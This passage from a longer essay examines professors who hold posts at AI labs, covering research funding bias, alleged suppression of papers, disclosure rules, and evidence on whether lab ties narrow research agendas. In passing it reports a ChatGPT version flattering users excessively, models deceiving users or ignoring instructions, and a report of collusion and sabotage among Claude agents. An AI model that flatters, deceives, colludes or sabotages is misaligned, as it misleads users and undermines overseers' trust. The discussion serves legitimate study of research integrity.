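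The 97% figure is less striking than it looks, because it leaves out 16 of the 49 professors who had written about AI ethics and counts a summer internship many years ago the same as a current salary. Mohamed Abdalla's past internship at Google would count as a tie too. The figures show that ties were common at four elite universities, but not that the ties changed anyone's conclusions.

Abdalla and Abdalla called their analogy between technology and tobacco companies imperfect and polarising. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is harder to prove that an algorithm caused harm than that smoking caused a death. No lawsuit has forced the technology companies to release their files, so Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that the companies set out to corrupt research. They also acknowledged that critics can hardly study a company's systems without its permission.

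The tobacco analogy is weaker still for alignment. Tobacco companies gained nothing from proof that cigarettes kill, but an AI lab has commercial reasons to learn when its model deceives users or ignores instructions. The lab has less reason to publish what it learns, or to fund research whose conclusion might be that it should stop training larger models.

Abdalla and Abdalla considered company funding more acceptable for research on technical problems than for research on technology's effects on society. Alignment includes both kinds of research. Approximating a Hessian is a technical problem, but an estimate of how dangerous a model is may affect whether a government lets the company sell it.

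### The critics of 2026

The 2018 dispute was largely about students and departments. By 2026, labs were also hiring professors to inform the public about AI's effects, and critics worried more about what those professors were free to say.

Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that he had received policy papers that former academics had written but their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He did not name the companies and said he didn't really blame them, because they were "not in the business of truth-telling". Carson chairs a political campaign group with backing from Anthropic and employees of leading AI companies, so he has no obvious motive to invent a story that embarrasses the industry. But without the papers or the employers' reasons, nobody can tell whether the papers revealed trade secrets, contained mistakes or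 were merely unwelcome.

Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's impact on workers, worried that the new recruits might not be able to speak freely, because few experts both understand the technology and have the public's trust. She also expected them to press their employers to release more data, and said that Anthropic had already shared its usage data openly.

A Google spokesperson replied that society needs more research and data so that decision-makers can respond to what is happening. Tiku also quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who said in May that the company's research produces better data for the world even when the findings are negative, and Chatterji, who defended OpenAI's practice of publishing quickly. None of these statements is about whether a company blocks papers, and Clark and Chatterji made theirs before the article appeared.

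Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, were less concerned about censorship than about knowledge becoming concentrated in the labs. They work at Stanford and the University of Texas, and have friends and colleagues who left for the labs. They write that the median researcher at OpenAI gets 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labour, and uses models months ahead of the public ones. They worry that if professors and students keep leaving, society could lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. This is a better argument against leaving a university than against splitting one's time, since a half-time professor still teaches, but the economists who joined labs in 2026 are on leave from their universities.

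In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, used an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to ask safety-minded staff to resign. Bengio (2026) wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He blamed attachment to the work rather than pay, and a ban on fees or shares does not address that attachment.

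Later that month, Christopher Stubbs's move to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust raised a question about Harvard's own dealings with the lab. As senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Stubbs had helped secure access to several companies' models, including Claude, and helped design guidance on using them. Anthropic announced his appointment less than three weeks after the dean said Stubbs was stepping down as adviser, The Harvard Crimson reported. He is staying on the faculty's AI committee. His successor, Douglas Finkbeiner, spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who sits on Harvard's highest governing body, served on the same trust until August, when he became Anthropic's global affairs officer.

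There is no public evidence that any of them favoured Anthropic. But Harvard is investing in wider access to commercial AI models, so people with ties to one supplier could end up advising on purchases from that supplier. Stubbs referred all questions to Anthropic.

### The case for holding both posts

Professors who hold dual posts say they can do better research. Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London and DeepMind, told Matthews that he joined the company mainly to do research full time, with "fabulous resources" and excellent colleagues. On the NYU Center for Data Science website, LeCun describes a division of labour, with academic-style research at the university and projects that suit industry at a company lab up the street. Kearns and Roth learned at Amazon about practical problems that had not come up in their university work.

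Several professors also say they kept their independence. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who spent most of his time at Facebook, told Axios that researchers there chose their own subjects and could publish results that reflected badly on the company. Shanahan had worried about losing his independence, but after a year he reported no problem. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Uber's chief scientist, said that Uber had to protect commercially sensitive information but that the norm in his field was openness. He said he would speak out if the company violated his ethical standards.

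Such a promise is more credible from a professor than from most employees, because a professor with tenure or a right to return from leave can quit in protest and still have a job. In this respect, a joint appointment is safer than a permanent move to industry, though unvested shares would weaken the advantage.

Some alignment research also needs internal access to a lab's models, as the work on influence functions and rare failures did. If everyone who puts safety first followed Bengio's advice, the labs would have fewer people able to find a dangerous fault before release. Resigning is better if departures would slow a company or alert the public, but staying is better if the company would carry on with less careful staff. Neither side has good evidence about which would happen.

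These professors are probably sincere, but that is limited evidence that their judgement is unbiased. Farnam Street's *Can one person successfully play different roles* reproduces the abstract of a paper on the psychology of conflicts of interest. The paper found that ties to an interested party easily influence people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they have clear incentives to be objective. Professors who have publicly turned down the labs also have a motive to believe they chose well.

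### What is documented

The best-documented interference comes from Google. According to internal documents that Reuters obtained in 2020, the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required them to consult its policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain topics. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) recounts that Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in December 2020. Gebru said the cause was a paper on the risks of large language models, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

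Other evidence concerns social media companies. Tiku notes that employees of firms such as Facebook and YouTube have alleged that their employers withheld research on harm to users, or have leaked evidence of this. Aleksandr Kogan, the Cambridge researcher at the centre of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, told Matthews that Facebook "clamped down hard" on publications after a 2014 study of its users' emotions caused an outcry. Kogan worked with Facebook until 2015, but he is not a neutral source.

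These cases mostly concern employees, not professors with dual posts. The public record on the professors contains a few admissions and unanswered questions. Moore told Matthews that he wouldn't criticise a company in public over a passing frustration, because the university usually had a larger relationship with it. DeepMind's spokeswoman did not answer Matthews's question about whether the company restricted what jointly appointed academics could publish.

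Some contact with a company before publication is harmless. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) said he had shared the post with Anthropic's communications staff but was speaking only for himself. Sharing a draft becomes suppression only if the company can require changes or stop publication.

No public evidence indicates that a lab suppressed or altered a result in any of the seven cases of theory transfer, but suppression leaves few traces, so this is only mildly reassuring. Outsiders can also check much of the work, as they did with influence functions and the debate proof. A forecast of AI's effect on jobs that relies on a lab's private data would be harder to check.

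The claim that lab money biases alignment research is an inference, mostly from other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* cites a 2007 review of nutrition research, which found that studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely as studies with no industry funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. That is a good reason to expect some bias in AI research, but nobody seems to have made the same comparison for alignment papers.

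### Rules and remedies

Disclosure is the most common remedy, and universities require more of it than computing conferences do. Harvard Medical School's faculty must report all outside employment, including unpaid jobs and many honorary or visiting appointments. The school reasons that loyalty to a company can influence people's judgement even when they are not paid. But reporting a post to the university does not by itself inform students or readers of a paper.

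The main language processing conferences do not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* examined 58,687 of their papers and found that 27.65% had an author with a company affiliation, rising to more than a third in 2024. It counts every such paper as having a conflict of interest, including those written only by company staff, so the figures overstate how often professors have one. It recommends a simple statement or checkbox at submission.

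Economists face weaker conflict-of-interest rules than doctors or lawyers. The American Economic Association's journals have required authors to disclose financial interests since 2012, so Conlow (2024) slightly overstates the case in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Academic Economists in Law and Policymaking* by writing that economics has no rules that forbid conflicts of interest or require their disclosure. But the journals' requirement doesn't cover reports for policymakers that a lab publishes elsewhere.

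A byline is at best a partial disclosure, because it omits a professor's pay and shares and sometimes one of their two posts, as with Grosse and Piliouras.

Medicine's experience suggests that disclosure is not enough. Medical researchers routinely declare their interests, yet studies still find that industry-funded research is more likely to favour the sponsor. Some of this difference may have innocent causes, such as companies choosing to test their most promising drugs. Abdalla and Abdalla regard disclosure as a sign that a problem exists, and want people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent of technology companies.

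Limits on outside time protect students and colleagues more than they protect a professor's judgement, because a professor who spends one day a week at a lab may still own enough of its shares to care about their price. A reader's 2012 comment on Bradley's *Larry Summers on Education Technology* (2012) quotes Harvard's policy on outside work as giving priority to "obligations to students, colleagues, and the University". The University of Washington explicitly limits the share of time a professor can give to a company. The Max Planck Society, Germany's main network of basic research institutes, had no joint appointments in 2018, and its president told Matthews that the society wanted to define its own ethics rules.

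A guarantee of the right to publish deals with Carson's complaint more directly. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) set out a scheme to give independent scholars access to company data. Charitable foundations paid for the research, and the company had no right to approve the papers. But the right to publish is worth less if the company controls the evidence. The first partner, Facebook, took much longer than planned to supply the data, and in 2021 researchers learned that one dataset had left out about half of its American users.

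Recusal means staying out of a decision in which one has an interest. A professor with a post at one lab might decline to review papers from its rivals, advise the university on buying its products, or be the sole supervisor of a student whose work the company could use. Morrisett and colleagues recommend a written plan for managing such conflicts before any long leave begins. Recusal is probably the easiest remedy, but it cannot cover the professor's own research on the lab's models.

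Unpaid or equity-free posts would remove the direct financial loss from an unwelcome finding, but not loyalty to colleagues, the wish to keep access to a model, or hopes of a later job. Unpaid posts would also favour professors who can afford to take them.

*Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) recommends that universities stop treating work with industry as prestigious, so that academics feel free to decline it. Harvard's Catalyst Professorships, which began in 2024, by contrast encourage professors to maintain ties with the private sector. Two of the first three holders are Boaz Barak, who is also on OpenAI's technical staff, and Michael Brenner, who does AI research for Google.

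Strict rules also have drawbacks. Epstein (2010) warned in *How Conflict-of-Interest Rules Endanger Medical Progress and Cures* that broad restrictions on doctors' ties to drug companies would lower the quality of research and delay treatments. In alignment, a ban on dual posts might push professors to leave their universities. No study appears to have measured whether any of these remedies makes AI research more reliable. Universities could start by comparing a professor's papers from before and after they took a lab post, which would require a public record of when each post began and ended.

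## Whether lab posts narrow research agendas

Critics of joint appointments worry that ties to labs influence which questions professors ask as well as what they report. The testable claim is that these ties shift academics towards the problems that labs have and the methods that need labs' resources, and away from everything else. If so, professors with posts should write more about language models, for example, and less about medicine than they would have otherwise. The ties could also affect their students, and colleagues who have no post but hope for one.

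In 2020 a leading AI conference held a debate on whether academics should focus on problems "not of immediate interest to industry". Ahmed and Wahed (2020) describe the debate in *The De-democratization of AI*. They expected companies to influence the direction of research but acknowledged that they had no concrete evidence of how. Several researchers have since tried to measure this influence.

### Professors with two affiliations

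The most direct evidence comes from *I, Google* (2023), by Daniel Yue of Harvard Business School. Yue found 3,965 AI researchers in publication records who had listed both a university and a company on the same paper, and compared the papers each wrote with company colleagues to those they wrote with university colleagues in the same year. In 2018, for example, Joelle Pineau of McGill University and Facebook wrote about deep reinforcement learning with industry colleagues, while her papers with only university colleagues covered cancer treatment in mice and a smart wheelchair.

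A paper written entirely by company authors was 6.8 percentage points more likely to be in computer science than one with no company authors, and 2.6 points less likely to be in medicine. Only about 5% of the papers were in medicine, so the 2.6-point difference is a relative reduction of 53%. The relative reductions for biochemistry and physics were 74% and 10%.

These results fit the claim, but they compare two parts of one person's work rather than that person's work with and without a post. Pineau might have written all of those papers anyway and divided them between two employers. Or, without the Facebook post, she might have written several more papers on health. Yue's comparison could look the same in both cases. AI researchers told Yue that people with two affiliations carefully manage which projects belong where, because they worry about companies interfering with their university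 work. That makes the first explanation more plausible.

The subject labels are also coarse because they come from the journal or conference. A paper on alignment and one on advertising would both normally count as computer science. Most people in the sample listed two affiliations in only one year, so the results may not apply to a professor who spends a decade at a lab.

Yue also found that company involvement was associated with 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the statistical model. This is compatible with narrowing, because a company can change the topic and still produce a more valuable paper. Suppose a professor could pursue a medical idea with a scientific value of 9 and a commercial value of 2, or a language-model idea with values of 6 and 8. In Yue's theory, a university team picks the medical idea and a company team picks the language-model idea, but the company's resources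 multiply the scientific value of whatever it picks. If they double it, the language-model paper has a scientific value of 12, compared with 9 for the medical paper.

At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement received 202% more citations than papers without it. Among papers by people with two affiliations, the gap was 71%, and it shrank to between 12% and 44% once Yue compared papers by the same author in the same year and adjusted for their co-authors' experience. Most of the original gap therefore came from differences in who works with companies rather than from the effects of working with them. Self-selection may also explain differences in research topics, since a professor who already studies language models is more likely to want a lab post and to be offered one.

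Studies of people who move to industry have the same problem. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of OpenAlex publication data, found that young and highly cited academics are the most likely to move, and that their work then tends to become less novel and less influential. But companies often hire people just after a great success, and their next papers would probably look worse wherever they worked. An earlier version, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, compared movers with similar researchers who stayed. This helps, but it can't match people on their unpublished plans. Dinlersoz and Goldschlag (2026) used US Census employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that those who moved to industry published less and patented more. Someone who keeps a professorship has more reason to keep publishing, so these results may exaggerate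 the effect of a joint appointment.

### What companies and universities study

Other researchers have compared whole institutions. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos used software to sort AI preprints into more than 500 topics. They then measured the diversity of company and university research in several ways. One measure, the Rao-Stirling index, is

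Σ p_i · p_j · d_ij

where p_i and p_j are the shares of work on topics i and j, and d_ij is the distance between those topics, which is small if they often appear in the same papers. The sum counts each pair of topics in both orders. An institution that divides its work equally between two kinds of language modelling, at a distance of 0.1, scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If it divides its work between language modelling and brain scans, at a distance of 0.9, it scores 0.45.

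Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without. The company papers were less diverse on all three measures, with three versions of each. Companies specialised in advertising, recommendation systems and using graphics chips more efficiently, while universities did more work on medical imaging, health care, law and ethics. But companies also did more work on one safety problem, adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model).

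The difference in research diversity between companies and other institutions was much less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 institutions and adjusted for how many papers each had published. Nine of their 18 regressions reveal little about companies because they include a separate term for every institution, which already captures whether it is a company. Companies were clearly less diverse in only two of the other nine. The narrowest institutions included Google and Microsoft but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, the four universities that worked with companies most. Companies may have influenced these universities, or leading institutions of both kinds may pursue whatever is most promising. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and don't claim to have found a cause. Their data end in August 2020, before ChatGPT and most of the work on aligning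 language models.

Poleg's *Corporate Participation in AI Research by Topic* gives more recent figures. It compares the 12 largest AI topics in 2016–2020 and 2021–2025, and finds that companies' participation still varies sharply between topics instead of rising evenly.

Within safety research, companies concentrate on what happens before a model's release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI. The company papers dealt mainly with alignment and model testing, and less with problems in use, such as bias. The paper says that only academics now work on ethics and bias. That seems too strong for companies in general, given Kearns and Roth's work on speech recognition at Amazon, but it may hold for the companies studied. The paper also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each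 had far more citations for safety research than any of the leading US universities in the study, so the companies' choices probably influence what others read and build on.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked at the same three labs more closely. They sorted all 80 of the labs' relevant papers from January 2022 to July 2024 by approach, and considered what incentive a company would have to pursue each one. They found few or no papers on three approaches, and did not expect the labs to gain much more reason to pursue them:

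- multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems that interact
- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them
- safety by design, which means building AI systems that are inherently safe

The forecast about multi-agent safety quickly became outdated. By August 2026, when Anthropic reported on collusion and sabotage among Claude agents, the labs were selling agents, so such failures had become their own problem. This supports the idea that labs study the problems they have, but it also means a gap in their research can close when their products change.

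None of these studies separates professors with joint appointments from other authors. A university whose staff write many papers with a company may have no joint appointments, and a paper by a half-time professor may count as company research, university research or both. The studies describe the research agendas of the labs that professors join, but don't show whether joining changes a professor's own agenda.

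### Students and colleagues without a post

Industry may influence students more than professors, because most students will soon need a job. The share of new AI PhDs who went to work for companies rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% by 2020, according to the *Science* article *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, as quoted in beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) suggests that both graduates and established researchers may choose topics that improve their chances of an industry job. It adds that such influence is hard to measure, because nobody has to disclose it.

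A supervisor's lab post could add to this effect, since students of both Veitch and Grosse worked at the same AI lab as their supervisor. But Grosse and his student Juhan Bae were already studying influence functions in 2022, so Anthropic probably changed the scale of their research more than its subject.

Stephen Casper, who works on AI safeguards and governance and became a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School in 2026, argues that the prospect of a lab job is enough to restrict research. He told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic in mind. On this account, researchers who might apply to a lab have a reason, even without pressure from it, to pick topics it would value and avoid policy recommendations it would dislike. Pay adds to the incentive. Dinlersoz and Goldschlag found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earned $1.5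 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001.

If Casper is right, lab posts could affect people without them more than those who have them. Suppose five researchers in a field hold lab posts and 50 hope for one. If each of the 50 moves a tenth of their work towards what labs want, the field's research shifts as much as if all five post-holders had changed their subject completely.

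Casper vowed in May 2026 never to work for a big technology company. A friend in the US Congress had told him that lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with some industry affiliation, which suggests that experts have another incentive to seek one. He told Tiku that he would still take money from AI labs if it came through a third party.

His argument is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is one person's impression of his colleagues. People may hope to work at Anthropic because they already care about the problems it studies. Labs have also begun to hire economists and philosophers, often for work they did without a lab in mind, so imitating a lab's research isn't the only way to get hired. An economist who hopes for a post might start studying AI, which would narrow economics a little but broaden research on AI.

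*The field factor*, a study of scientific fields in general, provides indirect evidence. It finds that in fields where companies publish more, papers combine a wider range of existing knowledge but make fewer connections between distant subjects. This is consistent with Casper's view, but the finding covers whole fields, including academics with no company ties. Companies may also prefer to publish in fields where research already works that way.

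Some academics also drop topics because they lack resources. beSpacific reports Ahmed as saying that many of the researchers he and his co-authors spoke to had abandoned lines of work because they didn't have the computing power and engineers to compete with industry. In 2021 companies' models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, according to a summary on the website of UAEH, a Mexican university. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence that year, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

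People without access to a lab's models can also feel that their work is less relevant, the AI safety researcher David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The article notes that some lab employees report having little more access than academics do. If professors give up a topic because they lack resources, a lab post could let them return to it, as one let Grosse try influence functions on large models. The post then widens their choices, but only among topics the lab will support.

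### What a lab-shaped agenda might leave out

Casper also worries about the labs' influence because he thinks they favour the wrong problems. He told Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he was "pretty sure" he would press a button to stop research on scalable oversight and on aligning superintelligent systems if he had one. He believes most of the danger comes from careless or ill-intentioned people and from concentrated power, and that alignment research helps companies avoid those subjects. He would put more effort into standards, accountability and checks on power.

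Casper cites some public failures as evidence. In 2025 a version of ChatGPT began flattering its users excessively, and at the end of the year Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, let people make fake nude images of others. Casper argues that more alignment research would have done little to prevent either, because researchers had understood the first kind of failure since 2023 and the second depended only on what the company allowed.

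Casper also invokes the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who argued that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use. If alignment research halves the risk from each AI system but leads companies to deploy three times as many, the total risk rises by 50%. If they deploy only 50% more, it falls by 25%. Casper thinks the first case is plausibly closer to the truth, but he gave no estimate of how much more companies would deploy.

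It matters who makes this argument, even if its conclusion is wrong. A professor who develops debate protocols at Google DeepMind is unlikely to propose that everyone stop work on scalable oversight, even if no one forbids the proposal. Casper's technical research aims to remove dangerous abilities from models and to make freely available models harder to tamper with. The labs have less commercial reason to pursue the second aim because most of their best models are not freely available.

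### Three professors before and after

The careers of Grosse, Larson and Piliouras give a rough idea of how a professor's topics change. The table lists only some of their main subjects.

| | Before the lab post | Since the lab post |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Grosse | Faster training of neural networks, generative models, prover-verifier games, influence functions | Influence functions for large language models, forecasts of rare failures |
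| Kate Larson | Rules for auctions and negotiations between agents with limited computing power, voting | Voting as a way to rank AI agents, cooperation between AI systems, RLHF as a voting rule |
| Georgios Piliouras | How players learn in games | AI debate, alongside work on equilibria |

Larson, Piliouras and Grosse all moved towards problems that labs have, but their methods changed much less. Larson still uses voting theory and Piliouras still studies equilibria. Only Grosse clearly took up work that depends on a lab's resources. But his earlier work on prover-verifier games was also about alignment, so his interests may have led him to the post, rather than the post changing his interests.

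Three cases prove very little, especially when the professors were chosen for their alignment work at a lab, which guarantees that they moved towards alignment. The rest of the field was moving in the same direction. Ariel Procaccia and Vincent Conitzer, who also study social choice, turned to RLHF in the same years, and their papers on it list no frontier lab. If half of all similar professors took up the labs' problems in this period, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three picked at random had all done so.

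Chad Jones moved the other way, from studying extinction risk to studying jobs and growth. But he has worked on growth for most of his career and had been at Anthropic for only a few months.

A better study would follow many professors for several years before and after they took a post, and match each with a similar professor who did not. If the share of one professor's papers that address labs' problems rose from 20% to 50%, while the matched colleague's rose from 20% to 40%, the post would account for at most 10 points of the 30-point rise. Even that estimate would be too high if the professor took the post because they already planned to change subject. Professors who turned down an offer for family reasons would make a better comparison, but universities and labs don't publish lists of them. Klinger and colleagues called for research on whether academics' topics change when they move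 into industry, and nobody seems to have studied this yet for joint appointments in alignment.

### Whether posts broaden the labs' research

Supporters of joint appointments can reply that professors also influence the labs. If companies' research is narrower than universities', hiring a voting theorist makes a lab's research more diverse. Google DeepMind has published on maximal lotteries and the complexity of debate, and Anthropic on extreme value theory, none of which is an obvious subject for a company that sells chatbots. Combining research traditions can also produce advances. Klinger and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go by combining deep learning with older methods of searching through possible moves.

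However, the field as a whole can narrow even when individual institutions broaden their research. Suppose a university does only voting theory and a lab of the same size does only language models. The university then moves half its work to language models, and the lab moves a tenth of its work to voting theory. Both are now more diverse, but voting theory has fallen from 50% to 30% of their combined research. Klinger and colleagues warn of this possibility. They found weak signs that individual institutions were becoming more diverse while AI research as a whole was not.

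The labs also seem to adopt a discipline's techniques more readily than its questions. Google DeepMind has used social choice theory mainly to train and rank models, and much less to ask who should get a vote. Hadfield's proposal about norms has had little visible effect on the labs. A lab can test a technique on its next model, but a question about who should decide may have no answer that engineers can use.

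Labs can import only methods that someone has already developed. Influence functions and the maximal lottery date from decades before any frontier lab existed. If the prospect of lab work now draws students away from such subjects, labs might not notice the loss for decades.

Universities are still better placed to do long-term research. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, said that academia offers the freedom to pursue research for long periods without pressure for quick commercial results, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). The school's head of communications said its ties to industry complement its mission. Stanford lets tenured professors take two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, so they can still spend most of their careers on questions that did not come from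 a company.
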